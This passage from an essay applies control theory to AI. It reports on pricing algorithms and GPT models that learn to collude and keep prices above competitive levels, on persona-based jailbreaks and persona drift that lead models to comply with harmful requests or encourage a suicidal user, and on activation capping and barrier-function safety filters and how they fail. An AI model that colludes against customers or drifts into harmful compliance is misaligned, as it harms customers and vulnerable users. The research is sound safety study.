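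Two tests by Calvano and colleagues suggested that retaliation kept prices high in the main experiment, rather than a failure to learn how to compete. The profit gain was modest when they removed the programs' memory of past prices, which made retaliation impossible. It fell to 0.16 when they lowered δ to 0.35, which made retaliation matter little.

Calvano and colleagues used a forced-deviation test to look directly for punishment of price cuts. Once the programs' strategies had stopped changing, they forced one program to cut its price for a single period, then let both continue as before. If the pair had settled at 1.78, the other program cut its own price to about 1.54 in response. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the forced cut reduced the total discounted profit of the program that made it. Calvano and colleagues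 concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts and then resume cooperation.

### Recovery from a disturbance

A control engineer would call this return to high prices recovery from a disturbance. After learning ends, the state x is the previous pair of prices, and the two tables together determine the next pair:

x(t+1) = F(x(t)).

The high-price pair is an equilibrium of F. The forced cut moves the state away from this equilibrium, and F brings it back. Some sessions end in a short cycle of prices instead, and F then brings the state back to that cycle. In 92 per cent of sessions, prices returned from every one of the 225 possible states.

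These sessions have a simple Lyapunov function V(x), the number of periods the pair takes to return from state x to its long-run prices. V falls by exactly one each period until it reaches zero. Anyone with the two tables can compute it by following the path from each state. In one session that Calvano and colleagues mapped in full, these paths averaged 6 periods and none took more than 18. The high prices therefore have as good a stability certificate as the reactor's target temperature.

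Calvano and colleagues doubted that this was "simply a stable dynamic system" returning to rest, because after a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them. But a hanging pendulum that is pushed also moves further from its resting position before it comes back. Pricing programs can likewise punish a price cut and still be stable, as long as the punishment ends.

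A recent replication makes the mechanical description more plausible. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs and confirmed that the programs return to their usual prices after one is forced to cut its price. They then forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. A cartel member would have no reason to punish a price increase, yet in 960 pairs the other program cut its price, to an average of about 1.51, and both later returned to their usual prices. In 914 pairs, all 225 states led to the same resting point or cycle, so the programs would have returned to it after any disturbance.

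Trained pairs of tables returned to their earlier prices in 99 per cent of trials and took 5 periods on average, while pairs filled with random numbers returned in 70 per cent and took 14. The small number of states therefore doesn't fully explain why the trained pairs returned.

The replication also computed the best possible response to each program's fixed table. On average, a seller that knew its rival's table could have earned 17.5 per cent more than the trained program did. Calvano and colleagues had found that in about half their sessions, each program was already playing a best response to the other at the prices they reached. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that this earlier check covered only single price changes, whereas the most profitable plans involve several in a row. In five pairs trained under rules closer to the original ones, the possible gain was still 10.4 per cent.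 They conclude that prices stay high because the programs have stopped trying profitable deviations, not because none exist.

Simpler programs can reach high prices without anything that resembles a threat. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies sellers that repeatedly estimate demand from past sales and then set the price that looks most profitable. The two sellers experiment independently, but their prices come to move together. In the market above, a firm that raises its price by 0.01 from the competitive level loses about 2.1 per cent of its sales if it does so alone, but only about 0.2 per cent if its rival does the same. When prices move together, a seller that ignores its rival's price will therefore infer that customers hardly care about price, and will charge more.

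Customers pay the same high prices whether threats or poor estimates sustain them. The cause matters to regulators because they could find a punishment rule in a program's code only if the program uses threats.

### Would this happen outside a simulation?

The most obvious objection to the original experiment was that its programs learned slowly. With mid-range settings, they took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, which would be eight years at one price change every five minutes. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) calls real-time Q-learning impractical in actual markets for this reason, though firms could train programs in simulation first. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found that newer neural-network methods reached collusive strategies faster than Q-learning, but only in some runs.

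The size of the effect also depends on the set-up. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso measure where the average price lies between the competitive price (0) and the monopoly price (1). With the training time fixed, this index fell from 0.64 to 0.24 when they increased the number of possible prices from 15 to 100. Calvano and colleagues, who let training run until strategies settled, still found a profit gain of 0.70 with 100 prices.

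Language models don't need the long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), GPT-4 set each firm's prices for 300 periods. Each period, it received up to 100 periods of market history and its own notes from the previous period. It was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation or of the competitor also being a program. Prices rose above the competitive level in all the main variants. They were higher when the instructions included a warning against undermining profitability than when they included a note that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales.

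The models sometimes wrote in their notes about wanting to avoid price wars. To test whether these remarks affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset runs to an earlier period and replaced the model's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The next price was 0.039 higher on average. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered it by 0.038.

In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. The average price was 1.79, and average profits corresponded to a Δ of about 0.43. Language models can also collude by dividing markets. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on an experiment in which firms run by language models split several markets among themselves without communicating directly.

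Fish and colleagues also estimated how each GPT-4 seller's price depended on the previous prices. For the instructions that led to the highest prices, they found roughly

p₁(t+1) = k + 0.484·p₁(t) + 0.103·p₂(t),

where k is a constant that differs between sellers and runs. Suppose both sellers follow this equation with the same k. If both prices are disturbed by the same amount, the disturbance shrinks to 59 per cent of its size each period, so the market is stable. The resting price is k/0.413. With k = 0.74 it is 1.79, and with k = 0.61 it is 1.48, close to the competitive price. The constant has no effect on how fast disturbances shrink, just as the reactor's target had none. (The equation explains only about a fifth of the variation in prices, so it is a rough model of these sellers.)

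### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that in areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all the stations adopted it. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), reported in a summary with the same title that adoption raised a station's margin by about 15 per cent on average. Where every station in a small market adopted the software, margins were almost 40 per cent higher than where none did. Stations in these markets also became quicker to match a rival's price cuts, but not its price rises.

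Nobody outside the companies knew which stations used the software, so the researchers had to infer it. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two features of its pricing, such as the number of daily price changes and the speed of its responses to rivals, changed abruptly within four weeks. Adopters may differ from other stations in ways that affect margins, so the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether a given station would. This method works only if the brand's decision affects the station's margin through the software alone.

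The estimates changed as the study developed. In a 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues classified about 30 per cent of stations as adopters and put the average effect at 9 per cent. They later revised their method, and Clark and Ershov's summary gives the share of adopters as about 20 per cent. For markets with two stations, a 2020 draft reported an increase of 28 per cent, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) still quotes, but the 2021 draft reported 38 per cent. All versions find larger effects where stations face competition, which is some evidence that the software weakened competition. But the researchers say they know of no direct evidence that the companies behaved anticompetitively.

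The 2021 draft also found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted. The delay could come from programs slowly learning to avoid price wars, but it doesn't show what the programs learned.

### Testing one program or the whole market

If a regulator had required each program in the original experiment to pass a stability test on its own, both would have passed. Every price lay between 1.43 and 1.97, so each program's output was bounded. The tables were fixed after training, so the programs' rules could not drift.

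The high prices depended on which programs were paired, so testing one program alone could not have shown whether prices would be high. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept each program's table fixed and matched it with a partner from another training run, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13, and prices fluctuated near the competitive level. If both firms charge the average price, these index values correspond to profit gains of about 0.87 and 0.21. Calvano and colleagues saw a similar initial drop, from 0.85 to about 0.20, when they exchanged partners, but their programs could still learn and gradually raised prices again.

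Conversely, programs that are harmless separately can be unstable together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes two simple pricing bots on Amazon that in 2011 raised the price of a biology textbook to 24 million dollars by responding to each other's prices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one bot charges 0.99 times its rival's price and the other charges 1.2 times. Each bot responds to a bounded price with a bounded price, but every full round multiplies both prices by 1.188, so a 100-dollar book passes 24 million dollars after 72 rounds. A stability test of the two bots together, or almost any price ceiling, would have caught this before either bot sold anything.

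For the Q-learning programs, a test of the whole market would have found the Lyapunov function described above and passed the market despite its high prices. A measure that rewards convergence could even favor higher prices. Suppose one pair of sellers always charges 1.78, while another pair is in a price war and alternates between 1.43 and 1.55. The average change from one period to the next is zero for the first pair and 0.12 for the second, so the measure scores the first pair as better, even though its customers pay 0.29 more on average. A competitive market that stayed at 1.47 would also score zero, so the measure can't distinguish it from steady collusion.

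Calvano and colleagues' sessions show a mild version of this pattern. Sessions that settled on constant prices had an average profit gain of 0.86, compared with 0.79 for those that ended in cycles of three or more periods. Disturbances could also help customers, as the profit gain fell below 0.60 when a second firm entered and left the market at random.

A well-chosen price ceiling would have reduced the harm. With a ceiling of 1.60, the profit gain could not have exceeded about 0.43, even if both firms always charged the maximum. The existing ceiling of 1.97 was above the monopoly price and made little difference. Fish and colleagues also gave their language models a ceiling by telling them that no customer would pay more than a certain amount, but that amount was at least one and a half times the monopoly price. A regulator needs an estimate of the competitive price to choose a useful ceiling.

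Researchers needed the same estimate to detect the harm. In the simulations, they calculated the competitive price from the demand equation and the cost of production. In Germany, they compared retail prices with wholesale prices, and stations that adopted the software with stations that didn't. They also looked at stations without local competitors, because software that merely predicts demand better could raise margins there too. The rule that takes one pair of prices to the next contains none of this information. If each unit cost 1.35 to make instead of 1, 1.78 would be the competitive price, and the same two tables would return to it after every disturbance.

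## Keeping a language model close to its usual character

The pricing programs returned to their resting point whether or not it was good for customers, but chatbot developers work hard to make the resting point good. They first train a language model to predict text of every kind, which teaches it to write as almost any character. In *post-training*, they then teach it to answer as one character, a helpful and harmless AI assistant. If post-training succeeds, keeping the model near its usual character also keeps it near what its developers intended, and stability becomes a reasonable proxy for safety.

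In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on three openly available models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. In each, they found a quantity that tracks how close the model is to its usual character. In Qwen and Llama, they showed that keeping this quantity above a minimum prevents a good deal of harm.

### A coordinate for character

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer outputs a list h of several thousand numbers, called *activations*. This list is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and researchers have found that many concepts and character traits correspond to directions in that space. If v is a vector of length one in such a direction, the *projection* ⟨h, v⟩ is h's coordinate along it, computed by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding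 the products.

To find the direction that corresponds to the model's usual character, Lu and colleagues wrote five instructions for each of 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and oracle. They asked the model the same 240 questions under each instruction, which gave 1,200 answers per role. They then averaged the model's activations over the answers that another model judged to be in character. They also averaged the activations over 1,200 answers that the model gave as itself. The *Assistant Axis* is the average for the usual character minus the average for the roles that the model fully played.

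Subtracting any two averages gives a direction, so it matters that a second method found a similar one. Lu and colleagues computed the direction along which the roles differ most from one another, without using the default character. Its cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model, where 1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one. Bards, ghosts and tricksters lie at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants lie at the other, near the default character.

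The axis also affects what the models write. Lu and colleagues *steered* the models by adding a multiple of the axis to their activations while they answered. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the Assistant, it replied that it was born in São Paulo. Steering towards the Assistant made the models much less likely to give harmful answers in the voice of a villain.

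### Which conversations move it

Lu and colleagues then measured the coordinate during conversations of up to 15 turns, with other AI models playing the users. Each combination of topic, model and simulated user had 100 conversations.

All three models stayed near their default in coding conversations. Writing tasks had little effect on Qwen and Llama, but Gemma moved away somewhat, probably because users asked for particular creative voices. All three moved well away from the default in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Lu and colleagues call this *persona drift*. It followed messages that included emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience. Practical questions and editing requests kept the models where they were.

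To test whether this matters for safety, the researchers combined the 275 roles with 10 harmless questions to create 2,750 conversation openings. They followed each opening with 440 harmful requests, such as one for advice on a ransomware attack, and counted how often the model complied. The further the opening had moved the model from its default, the more often it complied, and models near the Assistant end very rarely did. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so position on the axis accounts for roughly 15 to 27 per cent of the variation in compliance between openings.

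A language model's distance from its resting point is informative about harm, because post-training has made the model behave well at that point. In the reactor and the pricing programs, by contrast, the stability test gave the same result for good and bad targets.

### Setting a lower limit

The intervention, *activation capping*, replaces the activations h at a given layer with

h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

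If the projection is at or above the threshold τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below τ, the formula raises it to τ.

For example, in two dimensions with v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 2, the vector h = (3, 4) has projection 0.6·3 + 0.8·4 = 5, so the cap does not change h. For h = (3, −1), the projection is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1, which is one too low. The cap adds one times v, giving (3.6, −0.2) and raising the projection to 2. The coordinate at right angles to v, along (0.8, −0.6), stays at 3. In a real model, the cap likewise changes only the coordinate along v, out of thousands.

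In control theory terms, the permitted set is the half-space where ⟨h, v⟩ ≥ τ, and ⟨h, v⟩ − τ serves as a barrier function. The pendulum's filter changed the motor's command so that the pendulum never crossed the boundary, but the cap moves activations back only after the network has computed them, and later layers can shift them again. The cap also lacks the theorem that a filter with a formal guarantee would have, connecting the limit to the text the model produces.

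Lu and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and thresholds. The best capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with a threshold close to the default character's own average. A threshold this close to the average makes the cap act quite often, although Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research, describes capping as a "light-touch intervention" that acts only when activations leave their normal range. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) applied capping to several retrained versions of Qwen and found that it changed the activations at 32 to 43 per cent of the positions they counted in generated text.

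### What capping prevented

The main test used *persona-based jailbreaks*, prompts that tell a model to play someone who would readily help with a harmful request. They are very effective. Across the three models they produced harmful answers 65 to 89 per cent of the time, while the same requests without a role did so at most 4.5 per cent of the time. Capping reduced the number of harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent in both Qwen and Llama. (Anthropic's summary gives the reduction as roughly 50 per cent.)

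This did not lower the models' performance on the four capability tests, which covered following instructions, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some scores rose slightly. Lu and colleagues chose the setting that did best on these same prompts and tests, so the figures may be slightly too favourable. Even with a 60 per cent reduction, more than a quarter of the attacks would still succeed.

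They then replayed several long conversations with the same user messages and the cap on. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was awakening and mentioned that relatives were worried. Without the cap, Qwen called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With it, Qwen gave measured replies and steered the user towards healthier behaviour. In another, a distressed user grew attached to Llama and eventually hinted at suicide, and without the cap Llama encouraged the idea. With the cap, Llama identified the message as a sign of serious distress, and it had already been suggesting that the user talk to other people.

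I find these replays more impressive than the headline figure. The constraint specified only how far the model could move from its usual character, with nothing about delusions or suicide, and that was enough to prevent very different kinds of harm. The limits on MCAS similarly reduced the damage from faults that the engineers hadn't foreseen. A conventional barrier function would require a designer to list every harmful reply in advance, and the designer would certainly miss some.

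Lu and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their evidence. AI models played most of the users, none of the three models tested was a frontier model, and all of them answered without the step-by-step reasoning that newer models use. Other researchers have begun to build on the findings about vulnerable users. *CoMPASS* (2026) is a benchmark in which one model plays a person seeking a one-sided emotional bond and a judge scores how far the other model resists at each turn. Running this benchmark with and without the cap would test the cap on a problem it wasn't tuned for.

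### Angels and demons

In the experiment with 2,750 openings, models playing a "demon" gave harmful answers more often than models playing an "angel", even though the two roles lie at similar distances from the default character.

Suppose we describe each character by two numbers, its position on the axis and one other coordinate. With invented values, the angel is at (1, 3) and the demon at (1, −3). A threshold of 2 moves them to (2, 3) and (2, −3). Both are now closer to the Assistant, but the difference between them is as large as before, because it lies entirely in the coordinate that the cap doesn't touch. The cap also corrects the angel as strongly as the demon, though the angel may have been doing no harm. This could matter to people who use chatbots for fiction or role-play, which the four capability tests did not cover. (In one replay, capped Qwen still took on a criminal role but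 suggested legal alternatives or refused.)

Steering a model along a direction with a reassuring name can even make it less safe. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) compared ways of giving a model a persona and measured how often harmful requests then succeeded. On the small model Llama-3.1-8B, a conscientious and agreeable persona was among the safest when a prompt described it, with a success rate of 3.8 per cent. When the researchers produced an equally strong version by steering the model's activations, the rate was 81.8 per cent. In that model, the direction for conscientiousness points away from the direction for refusing requests. The Assistant Axis did much better in its own tests, but its safety is an empirical finding about particular models, so a developer would have to check it again for each new one.

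### Does the character drift, or does it follow the user?

An analysis by Lu and colleagues suggests that a model's position on the axis depends mostly on the latest user message, rather than on small movements that add up over many turns, as the word "drift" would imply. They converted 15,000 user messages per model into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and used these to predict the model's position in its next answer. The latest message alone explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in position, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer.

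Let x(t) be the model's position after turn t and m(t) the pull of the user's message. If the pulls accumulated, we would have x(t) = x(t−1) + m(t), and a message would predict the movement better than the position. If only the latest message counted, we would have

x(t) = m(t) + noise,

and a message would predict the position. The second equation can also account for the low figure for movement. Suppose messages explain 65 per cent of the variation in position, and the pulls of successive messages have a correlation of 0.55, because people tend to stay on a subject. A message then explains

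0.45²·0.65 / (2·0.45·0.65 + 2·0.35) ≈ 0.10

of the variation in movement. So the published figures are compatible with a model whose position has no memory at all. The slow decline in therapy conversations could simply reflect users who write more and more distressing messages.

Another of the replayed conversations is harder to interpret. It began with an instruction to act as a broker of inside information, which pushed Qwen far from its default. After several ordinary questions about research and investing, Qwen was back in the Assistant's range. Lu and colleagues see an "Assistant attractor" here, but questions like these keep Qwen near its default anyway. The conversation therefore doesn't show whether Qwen would return on its own, the way a hanging pendulum returns to rest.

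Once its position on the axis was back in range, Qwen refused a request for help with a fake passport in half of the reruns. That is an improvement, but without a jailbreak the models had complied with harmful requests less than 5 per cent of the time. The opening instruction was evidently still affecting the model in a way that its position on the axis no longer showed. A control engineer would therefore not call that position the system's state, because it doesn't determine how the model will behave. The text of the conversation, which the model reads again at every turn, is closer to being the state.

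Real dynamics can also arise between the model and the user. Suppose the model has no memory and goes wherever each message pulls it, and each message pulls it 10 per cent further from the default than its last answer was. A distance of 1 then grows to 3.8 after 14 turns. The model would be harmless alone, but its interaction with the user causes escalation, as happened with the two bots that drove up the price of a biology textbook. A cap that keeps the model within a distance of 1.5 would stop this. The replays could not show this effect, because they used the original user's messages whatever the capped model wrote. A real user who received calmer answers might have calmed down too, or might have pushed harder.

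Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns without a human. All the conversations began in much the same region, as measured by the meaning of the text, but each model's debates ended in a different region. The same regions appeared with different random seeds and when the copies had no side to argue. When two different models debated, they pulled each other away from their usual end points. Claude Haiku moved its partners a lot and moved little itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily moved. These results are better evidence of an attractor than the passport conversation, though they concern the content of the text and not the Assistant Axis.

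An attractor of this kind may not be one the designers wanted. Ko and Geiping recall that when Anthropic let copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other in 2025, more than 90 per cent of the conversations ended in what the company called a "spiritual bliss" state. The copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanges of symbols.

Whether the change is gradual may also depend on the model. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) split the activations of two small models into thousands of features and looked for those that distinguish the Assistant from role-play and fiction. They call one group of these features "Immersive Simulation Mode" and regard it as a counterpart of movement along the Assistant Axis. Strong emotion from a user sometimes activates it in an ordinary conversation, and the replies become theatrical. Gemma enters the mode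 at once, while Llama moves into it over several turns. A limit on how fast the coordinate may change would suit Llama but act too late for Gemma. Capping works in either case because it checks the position at every token.

### When the default is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the usual character is a good one. Lu and colleagues distinguish constructing a persona from stabilising it, and capping does only the second. They warn that, without care, the Assistant could pick up unwanted associations from its training data.

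Kumar and colleagues came closest to testing what happens when construction goes wrong. They retrained copies of Qwen on invented articles and reports about how people use AI. In one version, the documents described most users as trying to exploit others. The resulting model attributed bad intentions to 78 per cent of harmless requests and helped with malicious ones more often than the original did. It had also moved further along the Assistant Axis than the models trained on other versions, so there was a shift for the cap to correct.

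Although the cap came from the original Qwen, the retrained model kept its beliefs about users almost entirely. In a game where it could send up to 10 dollars to another player and might get some back, it sent an average of 4.01 dollars without the cap and 3.29 with it. The average for a copy trained on documents about generous users fell only from 5.78 to 5.55 dollars, so the gap between the two models widened. Kumar and colleagues caution that the cap may not have removed every change in persona, but the distrust evidently did not depend on the coordinate the cap restored.

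If a developer had derived a new axis from the distrustful model, the result could be worse. The model's own answers would then define the default, and the threshold would sit near their average. Whenever a conversation moved the model towards a more trusting character, the same formula would move it back.

Some evidence suggests that moving a model towards the Assistant can undo bad training. Models that have learned to give bad advice in one field sometimes become harmful in others, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) examined a Llama model that had learned bad medical advice and gave misaligned answers 22.9 per cent of the time. Strengthening a single feature, linked to statements about being an assistant, reduced this to 1.7 per cent. The researchers had chosen that feature because the bad training had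 suppressed it. This suggests that a return to the Assistant helps mainly when the harm came from leaving that character, which does not seem to be the case in Kumar and colleagues' distrustful model.

Even a good default character is sometimes the wrong target. A medical school might instruct a chatbot to play a frightened patient so that students can practise. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews research on models that gradually abandon such assigned roles, perhaps because the instruction has less influence as the conversation gets longer. These models tend to drift towards their default behaviour. A cap on the Assistant Axis would not stop this drift and might speed it up. The medical school would instead need a limit that keeps the model close to the patient role.

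Researchers can build such limits to keep a model near any direction they choose, because the method is not specific to the Assistant. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses a similar cap to keep a model writing coherent English while its activations are steered. A developer who trains the model further has to check whether the old direction still represents the character they want.

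## Safety filters that bound a toxicity score

No theorem connects the limit in activation capping to the text a model produces. Several control engineers have tried to prove such a connection for another quantity, the score a text receives from a *toxicity classifier*, a program trained to recognise abusive or harmful language. They treat text generation as a trajectory, define the permitted set as all states that score below a threshold, and change the trajectory as little as possible to keep it in that set.

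### Filtering the next word

A language model generates text one token at a time, picking each at random according to the probabilities it gives every token in its vocabulary. *CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024), the earliest barrier filter for language models, treats the text so far as the state and each new token as a step.

Their test case was positive text rather than non-toxic text. Let h(x) be a classifier's score for "positive" minus the larger of its scores for "neutral" and "negative". The filter allows a token t only if

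h(x followed by t) ≥ γ·h(x),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. This is the barrier condition for a system that moves in steps. If h is 0.5 and γ is 0.4, any token that leaves h at 0.2 or more may pass. With γ = 0 the text only has to stay positive, and with γ = 1 it may never become less positive.

The filter sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero and scales up the rest. If "fine", "awful" and "great" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the filter forbids "awful", then "fine" rises to 0.71 and "great" to 0.29. Miyaoka and Inoue prove that no other distribution that satisfies the condition is closer to the original in Kullback-Leibler divergence.

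A later version, *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (2025), tests the filter on Llama 3 8B with 50 Reddit openings for which the classifier had not rated the unfiltered model's continuation as positive. By construction, the classifier rates every filtered text as positive. A second language model rated the filtered texts less favorably. Its average positiveness rating was 0.24 without the filter and between 0.35 and 0.39 with γ from 0 to 0.8.

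At γ = 1 the rating rose to 0.66, but the text became incoherent. One reply that began by agreeing with somebody ended in "#fantastic story. #lovely #fun #easter #eaa." The score kept rising, as the strict condition required, but so few tokens met that condition that the filter rejected about 10,500 per text, compared with 300 to 575 at the other settings.

A filter that checks every token can also be too strict about sentences that start badly and end well, such as "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" Miyaoka and Inoue therefore built a version that checks three tokens at a time. With two candidate continuations at each step, it never produced a text that the classifier rated as non-positive, whereas an existing method that picks the better candidate did so 30 per cent of the time.

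None of this depends on what the score measures. *Topic Maintenance in Large Language Models Using Control Barrier Functions* (Senoo, Inoue and Miyaoka) applies the same filter to keep a chatbot on a given topic.

### Steering inside the network

Another group of filters acts before the network computes the probabilities. A transformer passes its activations through a stack of layers, each of which adds a change to its input. As Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, a standard method for solving differential equations numerically has the same form, with a small time step in place of each layer. One can therefore treat depth in the network as time and the activations of all the tokens as the state.

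Requiring this system to converge would be a mistake. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues passed a sentence through GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and fed the result back in several times. After four passes, the tokens had become so similar that they all decoded to "The". Proofs for simplified transformers predict this collapse. A toxicity classifier would presumably not flag this output.

In *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025) instead confine the trajectory to a permitted set. They add one token to the front of the prompt and use a controller to change that token's activations from layer to layer. Attention carries information from this token to the others, so the controller can influence the last token, which the model uses to predict the next word.

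Silvestre and colleagues prove that for almost every choice of attention weights, nearly any smooth score of the last token can serve as a barrier function. The main condition is that the score must change in some direction at every point outside the interior of the safe set. The theorem therefore applies widely, but it doesn't require the score to measure toxicity correctly. A toxicity score that was low for insults and high for kind words could meet the same condition, and the controller would then keep the model away from kind words. They report no experiments.

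### Adding a margin

This method keeps the score at or below the threshold but allows it to stay at the threshold, where a small error could push it over. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) adds a margin.

Let s be the toxicity score of the last token's state and τ the threshold. The *clearance* is

h = τ − s,

and the original safe set contains the states where h ≥ 0. Singh and colleagues require h to stay above a margin ε > 0, and they choose a larger target clearance c to which h should return if it falls lower. They combine the two requirements in a *barrier Lyapunov function*,

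V(h) = log(h/(h − ε)),

which is small when the clearance is large and grows without limit as h approaches ε. In their experiment τ = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and c = 0.3. V is then 0.41 at a clearance of 0.3, 1.10 at 0.15 and 2.40 at 0.11. If V stays finite, h can't reach the margin.

An ordinary Lyapunov condition would make V fall towards zero. That is impossible here, because the score can't be negative and so the clearance can't exceed τ. Singh and colleagues ask for less:

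V̇ ≤ −β(V(h) − V(c)), with β > 0.

Since V falls when h rises, the condition sets a minimum rate of change for the clearance, and that minimum depends on the current clearance. With β = 2, a clearance of 0.2 must grow at a rate of at least 0.12. A clearance of 0.4, which is above the target, may shrink at a rate of up to 0.28.

The controller can't set this rate directly. It moves the first token, which changes how the last token moves, much as an accelerator pedal changes a car's speed and only then its position. Singh and colleagues therefore turn the condition on h into a condition on an auxiliary quantity that includes the rate of change of h. It has the form

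a + g·u ≥ b.

Here u is the control input, a is the *drift*, the rate at which the auxiliary quantity would change without any input, g is the *control gain*, the effect of each unit of input, and b is the required rate. Many inputs usually satisfy this inequality. The filter takes the one closest to a nominal input u₀, the input that would apply if there were no safety condition. This is a small optimisation problem with an exact answer:

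u = u₀ + g·max(0, b − a − g·u₀)/|g|².

In an example where every term is a single number, the drift is −0.4, the gain is 0.5, the required rate is −0.1 and the nominal input is zero. Without control, the quantity falls faster than allowed, with a shortfall of −0.1 − (−0.4) = 0.3. Each unit of input adds 0.5 to the rate, so the correction is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The quantity then changes at the required rate, −0.4 + 0.5·0.6 = −0.1. If the drift had been −0.05, the condition would already have held and the filter would have made no correction.

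If the gain were 0.05, the same shortfall would need a correction of 6, and with a gain of zero no correction would help.

### What the theorem covers

Singh and colleagues prove that the clearance never falls below its starting value or the target c, whichever is smaller. The result applies to a trajectory that starts with more clearance than ε and isn't losing it too fast, for as long as it stays in a region where the assumptions hold.

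The guarantee requires the network to behave like the continuous-time model, in which depth is time. That model leaves out the discrete layers, limited numerical precision and random word sampling of real transformers. The classifier must be twice differentiable, and its gradient must not be zero anywhere in the region. The controller must be able to apply an input of any size at every instant, and the attention weights must let it influence the last token in every direction. This last condition holds at any given state for almost all weights, but anyone relying on the guarantee has to check it for their own model across the whole region.

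The starting condition may matter most in practice. The guarantee does not cover a prompt that already has too little clearance, and Singh and colleagues do not say how to handle one. Someone trying to get toxic text from a model is likely to write such prompts.

The filter was tested on a transformer with two tokens and a single attention head. Each token is a point on a circle, and the score is one minus the cosine of the angle between the second token and a fixed "safe" direction. The threshold of 0.5 allows angles up to 60 degrees, and the margin of 0.1 reduces this to 53 degrees. In 150 trials without disturbances, the score never crossed the threshold, with or without the margin. At its closest, the score was a median of 0.34 below the threshold with the margin and 0.08 below it without.

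The clearance fell below the margin in 1.3 per cent of trials, which the theorem rules out. The theorem assumes that the input changes continuously, but the program updated the input in steps. Singh and colleagues think this probably explains the breaches but have not confirmed it.

The extra clearance required much larger control inputs, with the typical size rising from 0.43 to 24.2. An adversary who could disturb the input by up to 0.1 pushed the score over the threshold in 18 per cent of trials with the margin and 55 per cent without it. When the limit on the disturbance was 0.2, the figures were 65 and 78 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance with 40 trials in each condition.

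This transformer produced no text, so the experiment can't show how such large corrections would affect text quality. Singh and colleagues write that their guarantees concern the model and the score, "not … the behaviour of a deployed LLM".

### An error bound for a copied classifier

The correction formula requires the slope of the score, but many toxicity classifiers have kinks where the slope is undefined, and some give outsiders only a score for each text they submit. Singh and colleagues therefore run the filter on a smooth approximation of the classifier and account for the difference between the two.

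Suppose the copy's score never differs from the original's by more than η. If the filter keeps the copy's score at least ε below the threshold, the original's score stays at least ε − η below it. For example, if the threshold is 0.5, η is 0.02 and ε is 0.05, the copy's score stays at or below 0.45 and the original's at or below 0.47, which leaves a margin of at least 0.03.

The bound has to hold for every state the system could visit, so an average error of 0.02 on a test set is not enough. It also covers only errors in copying the classifier, not errors in what the classifier measures. If the original scores a courteous blackmail letter at 0.10 and the copy scores it at 0.11, the copy is accurate, but the letter still passes, well below the toxicity limit. Similarly, Boeing's comparison of two flight computers can't detect a false reading that both computers use.

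One could define a second error, the largest difference between the classifier's score and the actual harm, and subtract that from the margin too, but computing it requires a separate way to measure harm. For the blackmail letter alone, the difference might be 0.8, which is more than the whole threshold.

### BarrierSteer

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents BarrierSteer, the barrier filter with the most test results. It uses a barrier function learned from examples of safe and unsafe answers, and doesn't use toxicity.

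They collect the activations a language model produces while writing each answer, and train a small neural network b to be non-negative on activations from safe answers and negative on activations from unsafe ones. Every token in an unsafe answer counts as unsafe, even in a polite first sentence, so the network can learn to detect signs that an answer will become unsafe as well as offensive words.

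When the model writes, its activations move from one token to the next. If the learned condition fails, BarrierSteer replaces this movement with the closest movement u that satisfies

∇b·u + α·b ≥ 0,

where α sets the strength of the correction. The solution has the same form as the formula above. Tran and colleagues assume that they can move the activations in any direction, so they don't need to work through a controlled first token.

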